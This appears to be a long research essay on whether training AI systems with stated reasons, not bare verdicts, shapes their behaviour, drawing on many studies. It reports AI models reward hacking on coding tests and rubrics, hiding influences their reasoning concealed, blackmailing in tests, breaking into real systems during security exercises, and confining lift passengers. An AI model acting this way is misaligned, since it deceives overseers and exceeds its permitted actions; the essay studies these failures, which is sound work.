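An explanation can help in such a case even if it states a bad principle. Rating a restaurant higher because a review mentions its ambiance is a bad rule, but the instruction accurately described the training scores. Candid reasons might therefore be useful even when decision-makers would be embarrassed to publish them. If the American judges had recorded that they spared the general partly because he was likeable, a developer could have told the model so during training and made it less likely to adopt the habit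 of favoring likeable defendants. Nobody has tried this with human rulings, and those judges probably didn't know that sympathy had influenced them.

### When an explanation fails to register

Small changes in wording can make an inoculation much less effective. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to flatter users who proposed solutions to maths problems. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced the flattery, but the nearly identical "respond as if" reduced it much less.

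Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a wording by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between this strength and the wording's later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The check failed in a fifth case because no wording made the model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the same difficulty with emergent misalignment, where the instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. Asking it to play a villain worked better.

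The model also has to understand the explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. A partner's note reading "usual reasons" would likewise be useless to an agent that had never learned what those reasons were.

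Inoculation doesn't always fully remove the unwanted lesson. When Tan and colleagues told an inoculated model that it writes insecure code, some of the wider misbehaviour came back, even though that instruction had not appeared in its training and did not ask for anything malicious. They could not fully explain why.

They think inoculation works because training changes a model most when it was unlikely to give the answers it is trained on. If the instruction already calls for Spanish, a Spanish answer is likely, so training on it changes little. This may partly explain Anthropic's results too. The 10,000 refusals Claude wrote without extra instructions would already have been likely answers, so training on them changed little. Answers written under ethical instructions that the researchers then removed were further from what it would have said. Kutasov and colleagues also placed a ruthless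 instruction before well-behaved answers during training, and report that this reduced misconduct more. On this account, reasons help when they contain something the model would not have produced itself, which agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding about classifiers.

### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

If a model learns from the reasoning in its examples, bad reasoning should do harm even when every answer is right. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the supplied test cases was wrong. An honest solution fails that case, so a model can pass it only by cheating with special code for that input.

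They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They threw away the answers that an automatic check identified as cheating. One of the researchers then read many of the 146 remaining examples and removed two or three cheats that the check had missed. They trained the model on these honest answers and the reasoning that led to them, but left out the instruction to cheat.

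The trained model cheated significantly more often than it had before, on new problems of the same kind. The answers in the training examples were honest, but much of the reasoning still reflected the deleted instruction. In about half of the examples the reasoning mentioned the test cases, in a third it stated an intention to pass them, and in a fifth it noted that one of them was wrong. When the researchers trained on the same examples and left the instruction in place, cheating went down.

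The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. Still, every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. A plausible explanation is that the examples teach a model both to think about the tests and to answer honestly, and that the second lesson matters more for a model that already thinks about the tests constantly.

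Several readers of the study asked for a version trained on the answers without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed this would be valuable but had not run it. Until somebody does, it remains possible that the programs themselves carried some trace of the instruction. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the examples, which makes the visible reasoning the more likely cause. The study covers only one type of problem, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

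The result still matters to anyone who checks only the outcomes of reasoned rulings. A supervisor who approved the partner's first refusal because it was correct would not notice that the partner had given the wrong reason. An agent trained on the approved file would learn from the faulty reasoning as well as the verdict, so bare verdicts would have been safer in that respect.

### Rules that come with explanations

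Developers were training models to reason about written rules before Anthropic's experiments. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers gave a model written safety rules for different kinds of request and collected its reasoning about how they applied. They then trained the model to reason that way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. This worked better than earlier methods. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out the practical problem of giving a model the whole rulebook with every request, which this method avoids because the model can recall the relevant rule.

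The survey also describes a later study in which models trained on examples with simple reasoning were about as safe as those trained on examples with more elaborate reasoning. Elaborate reasons may therefore add little where the right answer is usually a plain refusal. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces some unsafe behaviour to the base model, the version before any safety training. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail similarly. They think that where Claude's safety training left gaps, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

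In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for most of its instructions and generally favors judgment over fixed rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It argues, among other things, that fixed rules can generalize badly. A model taught to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help them, may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

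To teach Claude this constitution, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on many invented documents about it, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. Some of the most useful documents discussed the constitution openly, like a student's essay on their country's constitution. The researchers added stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains why. In one experiment, the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although no story was about blackmail.

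Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to do better on open questions about values and to blackmail less, which suggests they did more than memorize the text. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models did not fully hold the values they knew, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

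None of this shows that the explanations in the constitution are responsible. Kutasov and colleagues do not compare the constitution with a version that has the same rules but no reasons. They also say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as theirs.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI had tried something similar two months earlier, with discouraging results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing. A second copy read documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and a third read neither. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. All three copies then went through the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning,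 with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In ordinary conversations, the copies trained on good examples usually behaved about as well as those trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject at all, even through stories of bad behaviour, may have made the models more sensitive to it.

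Documents that give reasons evidently don't guarantee broad improvement. But the experiment differs from Anthropic's in several ways that could explain the contrast. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, not the character the model would later play, and they came from a single type of scenario. Nothing in the extensive training that followed reinforced them. The blackmail test was also one of the few in which good examples clearly did better than bad ones, and Anthropic measured blackmail in its own experiments with documents.

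A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), found broad improvement with a different method. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in difficult conversations. The model then did better on 44 of 53 other tests than one that had received the same amount of training without these conversations. Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and reward hacking in unrelated areas, and training without health or science conversations improved the model's answers about health.

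This supports Anthropic's broader finding that good behaviour in one kind of situation can carry over to very different ones. We can't tell from this result whether reasons cause the carry-over, because Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded several traits together, including the ability to explain one's thinking, and did not train a second model on the same conduct without explanations.

An and Du, at the University of California, Merced, come closer to the case of a person giving rulings. They start from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios that people have annotated, and add utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based reasoning. They aim to train a model to apply one of these three ethical traditions consistently in new scenarios. The design suits the question because two traditions can support the same choice in one scenario and different choices in the next, as the partner's three possible reasons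 do. No group outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the comparison between plain and reasoned transcripts.

Anthropic's researchers have become more cautious. In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, since a method can work better than its predecessors and still fail often, but it is a reason not to read too much into a score near zero on three tests.

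Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the warning. Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic and others were running with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two faults in the models: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. Training on more examples of ethical reasoning may not fix the motivated reasoning, because a model that has learned to argue well about ethics can also argue for what it was already inclined to do.

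## Can stated reasons become a second proxy that training exploits?

The core of the second-proxy objection is that a model skilled at motivated reasoning would pass most checks on its reasons. A verdict is a proxy for what people care about, and a stated reason is a proxy for why they decided as they did. Training can reward a model for matching both, but neither reward depends on whether the reason produced the verdict. A model can choose the verdict by a shortcut, add the reason people usually give for such verdicts, and earn full reward, even though that reason played no part in its choice.

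The objection covers two gaps. The ruler's stated reason may differ from the real one, as it did for the shoppers who praised the knit of identical stockings. The model's stated reason may also differ from whatever produced its verdict. More careful rulers would narrow only the first gap.

### A false reason compared with no reason

Suppose four features were all present in every request a ruler refused and all absent from every request the ruler allowed, but only one was the actual reason for the refusals. A learner that has only the verdicts and picks one of k such features at random finds the actual reason with probability 1/k, or 25 per cent for four features. A learner that follows the stated reason finds it with probability p, the chance that the stated reason is true, which is 70 per cent if p = 0.7.

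But the learner with only the verdicts can keep all four possible rules and, instead of guessing, ask the ruler whenever they give different verdicts on a new case. The learner that follows the reason has only one rule, so nothing alerts it to a problem. If the reason is false, it will be confidently wrong in every case where the named feature and the true ground lead to different verdicts.

A learner that has both verdicts and reasons can combine the two approaches. It gives the named feature a 70 per cent chance of being the ground and each of the other three 10 per cent. In a new case, it adds up the chances of the features that favour each verdict. It gives the named feature's verdict a 90 per cent chance if two of the other features agree with it, and 70 per cent if none do.

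The table compares these learners on one new case, in which each feature is independently present or absent with equal probability.

| Learner | Chance that it asks | Chance that it decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, picks a rule at random | 0% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts only, asks whenever its rules disagree | 87.5% | 0% |
| Always follows the stated reason | 0% | 15% |
| Uses both, asks when less than 90% sure | 50% | 3.75% |

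The threshold of 90 per cent makes sense if a mistake is between five and ten times as bad as asking a question. If mistakes are worse than that, the learner should ask whenever any of its rules disagree, just as it would without the reason. A true reason reduces the number of questions, and keeping the other rules limits the damage from a false reason. This works only if the learner has a fair idea of how often stated reasons are true. If it treats every reason as certain, it gets the result in the third row.

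An ordinary reward model scores every new case without any human clarification, even when several rules fit its training data equally well. Bare verdicts are safer than false reasons only for a system that tracks what the verdicts leave undecided.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, built a judge model that can set a reason aside. The judge chooses the better of two answers with the help of a rubric, which here is a short explanation followed by a list of yes-or-no questions. They first tested how much the quality of the rubric matters, using 300 difficult comparisons. Good rubrics raised one judge's accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent, and bad ones lowered it to 49. (GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so some of this difference was built in.)

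They then trained the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. When the share of misleading rubrics rose from 10 to 90 per cent, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73 to 52 per cent, while the new judge's fell only from 76 to 70. A version built on a weaker model did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were helpful, perhaps because it rejected some helpful ones.

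### Reasons that do not drive the decision

Researchers can plant a known influence in a question and check whether a reasoning model mentions it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

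Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models, and averaged 54 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the influence. These rates are approximate, because when Young classified the same cases by three methods, the results differed by as much as 13 percentage points.

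The law firm's agent would learn much of what it knows from files and e-mails rather than from direct instructions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They asked 15 models about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue about the user's leanings. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and it either stated the leaning openly or left the model to infer it.

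When an answer took the side that the cue favoured, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when the cue was implicit. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. However, only about half of all answers took the favoured side, so some of the matches were probably coincidences.

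In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of influence because they changed one fact at a time, as in the experiment with the general's appeal. They asked seven models to decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

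Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the religious detail changed the decision, only 12 per cent of its responses cited religion as a reason. The effect is small, but a bank would want to know when religion had influenced a decision, and rewarding the model for giving acceptable reasons would not correct the decisions.

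Training on reasons could plausibly cause this mismatch, though these tests don't show that it did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reasoning that derives an answer from evidence can earn the same reward as reasoning that only looks as if it does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example from programming. A model asked to repair faulty code can submit a table of the answers that the visible tests expect, while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. Young also reports that when reinforcement learning taught models in the Anthropic study to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

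### Satisfying the wording

Developers can also reward a model for meeting a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, written in advance. A judge model marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share met. Rubrics show what can happen when training pushes a model hard to satisfy a written account of what people want. They differ from reasoned opinions, though, because nobody has ruled on the case, and language models write many of them.

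*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained with this kind of reward to answer medical questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by practising doctors and not used in training. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the doctors' criteria for that message, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

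The researchers blame the way the reward adds up the criteria. A reminder to drink water can raise the reward as much as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. To measure this incentive, they edited answers the model had written before training. Mentioning one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

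They then grouped the criteria without changing their wording, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. A version that also included conditions under which a group fails reached 36.8, still well below the score before training.

An agent could treat the partner's opinion in the same way. If it earned points for each of his concerns that it addressed, its reply could mention the secure portal, the estate and the firm's duty of secrecy, and then tell the daughter about the loan anyway.

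In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can exploit a rubric, one of which is learning to fool the judge that applies it. To measure this, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training on medical tasks. With a strong one, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

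A model can also meet the criteria properly and still get worse if the rubric leaves something out. After a model had medical training with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred its answers on 86 per cent of the questions when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 per cent depended on its being correct or leaving something out.

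The partner's opinion would probably have the same gap, because someone who explains a refusal rarely lists everything that a good refusal must avoid.

Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges without a rubric preferred the trained models in general conversation and in writing. Experts' explanations also improved reward models, but those models only compared answers they hadn't written, so they couldn't pad the answers with whatever the explanations praised. The risk is greater when the model that earns the reward also writes the answer.

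### Stretching a broad reason

Even a sincere and accurate reason can mislead if its wording covers too much. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The model learned from passengers that a deadly virus was spreading and that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were. When a couple then asked for the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them after reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. The wording of the law covers this case, but few people who support the law would want the couple confined.

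The researchers also tested five judge models on 56 rules adapted from a constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models leaned towards the broad reading overall. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. Giving all the judges the same instruction about how to interpret a rule usually reduced their disagreement.

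If the partner had written "client information is confidential", the agent might refuse to send the loan papers to the client's own accountant. The reason "she has shown no authority to act for the estate" is harder to apply to cases the partner didn't intend.

How far a reason extends can also depend on what is presented with it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, simplified 57 rules from OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour and gave them to six judge models, first one at a time and then all together. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and an AI replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule about regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw the whole set.

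Almost all the shifts were towards leniency. With two rules, the judges' verdicts on the whole set conflicted with their verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases. With all 57 rules, they conflicted in roughly 40 to 80 per cent. Some of the leniency may be justified, since lawyers also read each provision in light of the whole text. But someone who adds reasons to an opinion may unintentionally weaken the ones already there.

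Models also differ in how literally they read a rule. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judge models on Korean customer-support conversations, including 36 cases in which the client mentioned an exceptional situation only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading of the rule ranged from 43 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. Two agents given the same opinion by the partner could therefore extend it differently.

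Training can exploit this looseness because a model earns its reward under whichever reading the judge accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues examined more than 53,000 criteria that judges used in training had wrongly marked as met. In 29 per cent of them, the judge had accepted something related to the criterion instead of what the criterion required.

### Two checks instead of one

This shows that a stated reason is an imperfect proxy, but not that a verdict with a reason is a worse guide than a verdict alone. Judges can check both the verdict and the reason, so a model that relies on the wrong rule may fail the second check even if it passes the first. The second check helps less if the same wrong rules tend to pass both.

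Suppose a wrong rule passes the check on its verdicts with probability a and the check on its reasons with probability b. If ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other, the probability that it passes both is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The table sets a and b at 20 per cent. Its last column shows the chance that at least one of ten wrong rules passes both checks, if each rule passes or fails independently of the others.

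| Correlation between the checks | One wrong rule passes both | At least one of ten passes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 89% |

If the two checks are fully correlated, checking reasons adds nothing to checking verdicts. The last column matters because training in effect tries many rules and keeps whatever earns the reward. With 100 wrong rules, the chance that at least one passes both checks is 98 per cent even if the checks are uncorrelated. A second check makes exploitation harder, but a long enough search can still find a wrong rule that passes both.

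The calculation also assumes that a rule must pass both checks. If the reward adds the scores for the reason and the verdict, a fluent reason can make up for a wrong verdict, much as reminders to drink water made up for missing medical advice. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the two scores. When they rewarded reasons alone, their model's verdicts began to contradict its reasons.

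The rubric experiments suggest that verdicts and written criteria have different faults. Judges who gave only an overall verdict noticed a decline in quality that the rubric had missed, which exposed the exploitation of the stated criteria. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total rubric score rose. They then used overall preferences to identify aspects the rubric had left out, and added them. This generally produced better answers than training on one kind of reward or simply mixing the two.

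The errors are likely to be correlated when people invent a reason to fit a verdict they have already reached, as when a rater swayed by a confident tone calls the answer more accurate. Marking has a similar problem, the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained people who marked essays on the same scales. No model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the human markers, though the study leaves the question open. As a precaution, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge assess each criterion separately.

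Correlation is also likely when similar models perform both checks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured a smaller decline with a judge from the training judge's family than with an unrelated judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as their strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge may therefore make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

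Language models also resemble one another in the reasons they give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. Three leading models each matched the majority human verdict about 88 per cent of the time. For everyday moral cases, the researchers measured the overlap between two reasons as the number of principles both cited divided by the number at least one cited. The average overlap was 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models. A second language model is therefore probably a less independent check on a model's reasons than a person is. But people's reasons overlapped so little with one another's that a mismatch with one person's reasons is only weak evidence of a fault in the model's.

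A developer can reduce these correlations by having someone who has not seen the verdict check the reason against the facts. If a model does the checking, it should come from a different family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, in which a stronger judge from another family regularly scores the same answers that the training judge scores during training. Using a different family can reveal mistakes peculiar to one family, but not those that all language models share.

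Even independent checkers cannot help if the relevant facts have always occurred together, as the partner's three possible grounds did in the daughter's first request. Both checks can pass the wrong rule until a case such as her second message includes some of those facts without the others.

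## How can a stated reason be tested against further rulings?

The agent at the law firm can test the partner's reason without waiting a month for the daughter's second message. It can write a similar message itself and ask him to rule on it. If he says one fact decided a case, the agent writes a twin case that changes only that fact. He answers with a bare "yes" or "no", so the test doesn't depend on how well he can explain himself.

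### Two twins for one reason

Suppose the partner refused the daughter's first request and wrote "no authority, and nothing else counted". The first twin is the same message with the court document attached. She still writes by ordinary e-mail, and the client's request for secrecy is still in the file. If the partner's reason is true and complete, he will now let the agent reply, so a second refusal would show that the reason is incomplete or false.

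A refusal could mean that he never cared about authority, or that he had two grounds for refusing, each enough by itself. To find out which, the agent can start from a request he granted, such as one from an administrator who wrote through the portal about a client who had never asked for secrecy. The second twin is the same request without her proof of authority.

| What decides the partner's rulings | First twin: authority proved, nothing else changed | Second twin: authority missing, nothing else against telling |
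|---|---|---|
| Lack of authority alone | tell | refuse |
| Secrecy alone, or the channel alone | refuse | tell |
| Lack of authority or secrecy, each enough by itself | refuse | refuse |
| Lack of authority and secrecy, but only together | tell | tell |

Only the first row gives the answers that his reason predicts. If each of the three facts can count only towards refusing, these two verdicts confirm the whole rule. Refusal on the second twin means he would refuse every case without authority, because the others give at least as much reason to refuse. Permission on the first twin means he would permit every case with authority, because the others give no more reason to refuse. Two verdicts would also be enough with ten such facts instead of three.

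Without a stated reason, an agent would not know which two cases to ask about. Eighteen rules of this kind fit the original refusal and the earlier approval. Each further verdict can at best halve that number, so some of the rules would take at least five questions to identify. A stated reason is therefore useful even to an agent that doesn't trust it.

### Unnatural twins and rulers who save face

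Some twins cannot occur in real life. For example, the firm's portal may admit only people whose authority the firm has already checked, which would make the second twin impossible. The partner may then rule on what he thinks really happened instead of the case as described, much as some readers of the Julie and Mark story did not believe that the siblings would come to no harm. A more realistic twin might involve an administrator whose appointment has lapsed but whose portal account still works.

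Someone giving rulings may also answer a twin case so as to look consistent. The partner has just written "no authority", so he can see what the first twin is for, and he may say yes only because his stated reason requires it. The agent can make this less likely by changing the names and amounts and putting the twin among ordinary requests a few weeks later. The partner should agree beforehand to receive occasional test cases, because otherwise the agent is deceiving him.

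Consistency of this kind does not always invalidate the test. If the partner sticks to his stated reason from then on, it predicts his later rulings, even if he made the first ruling for a different reason. The test misleads when he follows the stated reason only in cases he recognises as tests.

With a large group of raters, a developer can show the original case to some and the twin to others, as Spamann and Klöhn did with the two versions of the general. No rater then has an earlier answer to defend. But the comparison tests what affects the group's rulings overall, and a fact that sways half the raters may have no effect on the other half.

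### How many reasons to check

Nobody can test every reason, but testing a random sample gives a good idea of how far to trust the rest. Suppose 30 per cent of the partner's stated reasons are false and the test always exposes a false one. The chance that nine randomly chosen reasons all pass is 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, so testing nine has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false reason.

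| Share of reasons that are false | Chance that nine audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 9 |
| 20% | 87% | 14 |
| 10% | 61% | 29 |
| 5% | 37% | 59 |

Finding one false reason takes far fewer audits than measuring how common false reasons are. If a quarter of the reasons were false, nine audits would catch at least one about 92 per cent of the time. But an agent that weighs stated reasons against rival explanations needs to estimate how often the reasons are false, and estimating a rate near 30 per cent to within ten percentage points would take about 80 audits.

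Real tests miss some false reasons. If a test exposes a false reason only 60 per cent of the time, nine audits have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one, instead of 96 per cent. True reasons can also fail the test if the partner rules inconsistently. Suppose every reason is true, each audit uses one twin, and the partner gives a careless answer one time in ten. At least one of nine audits will then fail 61 per cent of the time. The agent should repeat a failed twin before rejecting a reason, and resubmit a few old cases unchanged to see how often the partner contradicts himself.

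### Twin tests on a reward model

Twin tests are easier to run on a reward model than on a person, because a reward model can score thousands of altered cases. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain the scores of three reward models. Given two answers, the explainer proposes features, such as a friendly tone, that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers trained the explainer to favor claims that passed both tests.

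They tested the result on 300 new pairs of answers, with three claims for each pair. Depending on the models involved, 38 to 48 per cent of the claims passed both tests, but the explanations predicted which answer the reward model preferred 82 to 92 per cent of the time. An explanation can evidently predict the preferred answer even when changing the features it names does not change the score as claimed.

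Both figures need caution, because a clumsy edit can make a true claim fail and a false claim can pass by luck. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a false claim would pass a quarter of the time. To keep the edits small, He, Wu and colleagues had a language model first quote the passages that carry the feature. The editing model then had to preserve everything else as far as possible, including any errors. Someone writing twins for a person to rule on could do the same.

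The tests also helped to improve the verdicts. Features such as padding and more assertive wording ("you should expect" instead of "you can expect") raised one model's scores. The researchers added features like these to losing answers and retrained the reward models to still prefer the better answer. One model's accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

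### Reasons recovered from old verdicts

Most preference datasets contain only labels, and a developer usually cannot go back to the raters with twin cases. Some researchers instead try to infer the reasons from the labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose principles that would explain the choice in each comparison, such as preferring the more polite answer. Their method merges similar principles, counts how many labels each one predicts correctly, and keeps the best.

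In their hardest test on human data, they reversed the labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 of these comparisons and used them to judge 65 others. It agreed with 66 per cent of the reversed labels, up from 27 per cent without the principles. With the original labels, the principles didn't improve agreement, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of those labels.

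A short list of principles can thus preserve much of the information in a set of verdicts for use in new cases. But Findeis and colleagues stress that they cannot confirm the raters used these principles, and that several different lists may explain the same labels equally well. Some of their lists for the original labels included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which may describe what the raters did, though few would give it as a reason.

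In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared explanations that raters had written with features recovered by a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes a complicated input with a few features at a time. For each of seven datasets, the autoencoder learned up to 32 ways in which two answers can differ, and a language model named them. With about four features active in each comparison, a simple formula predicted the labels better than chance, and its improvement over chance averaged 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's.

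One dataset includes raters' own explanations, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons, 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one active feature, while 33 per cent matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random. So the raters were often describing a real difference between the answers. This doesn't show that the difference decided their choice, because a feature is active whenever the answers differ in that respect, whichever one the rater prefers. Movva and colleagues also say they don't know whether any of the features caused the raters' choices.

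They add that a dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers differ on the relevant point. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, no analysis of the labels can show whether people prefer formal answers. A twin case can supply the missing difference, as it does for the three facts in the partner's file.

### Asking people to confirm a recovered reason

When the person who made the rulings is still available, a system can show them the reasons it has inferred and let them correct those reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about themselves, for example that they love films with emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its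 strength on a five-level scale.

The researchers then measured how well a model of each person predicted choices it had not learned from. The table shows the percentage-point change compared with a model that used the same choices without the corrections.

| Kind of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (no reliable effect) |
| Change its strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

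Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. People in all four groups preferred the summaries of their tastes that took account of their corrections, including the film group whose corrections did not improve the predictions at all. A person's approval of a reason is therefore weak evidence that it will predict their next ruling, and a new ruling is a better test.

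### Reasons written for somebody else's verdict

Because human explanations are expensive, some developers have a language model write reasons for labels people have already given. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to justify known preferences, using about 40,500 examples with reasons. The model then wrote justifications for a million labelled comparisons that had none. It produced several drafts for each comparison, and the researchers chose the one most specific to the answers being compared.

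They trained a reward model on the result and ran three more rounds, each with half a million unlabelled comparisons. No human had ruled on these cases, so the reward model supplied the verdicts and the justifying model supplied the reasons. The final model scored 6.9 points higher on RM-Bench than an ordinary generative reward model built on the same language model.

In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to computer-generated images and added a check. They gave a language model that can read images two pictures and a hint about which one people preferred, and the model wrote reasons for that preference. They then removed the hint and asked the same model to work out the preference using its written reasons. About 72 per cent of the explanations passed this check, and the researchers discarded the rest.

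A smaller model trained on the surviving explanations predicted human preferences better than one trained on the large model's unaided judgments, by 6.8 percentage points on one benchmark for generated images and 17.3 on one for edited images. But the check shows only that the reasons are enough to recover the verdict, which is how Wang, Wei and colleagues define a valid explanation.

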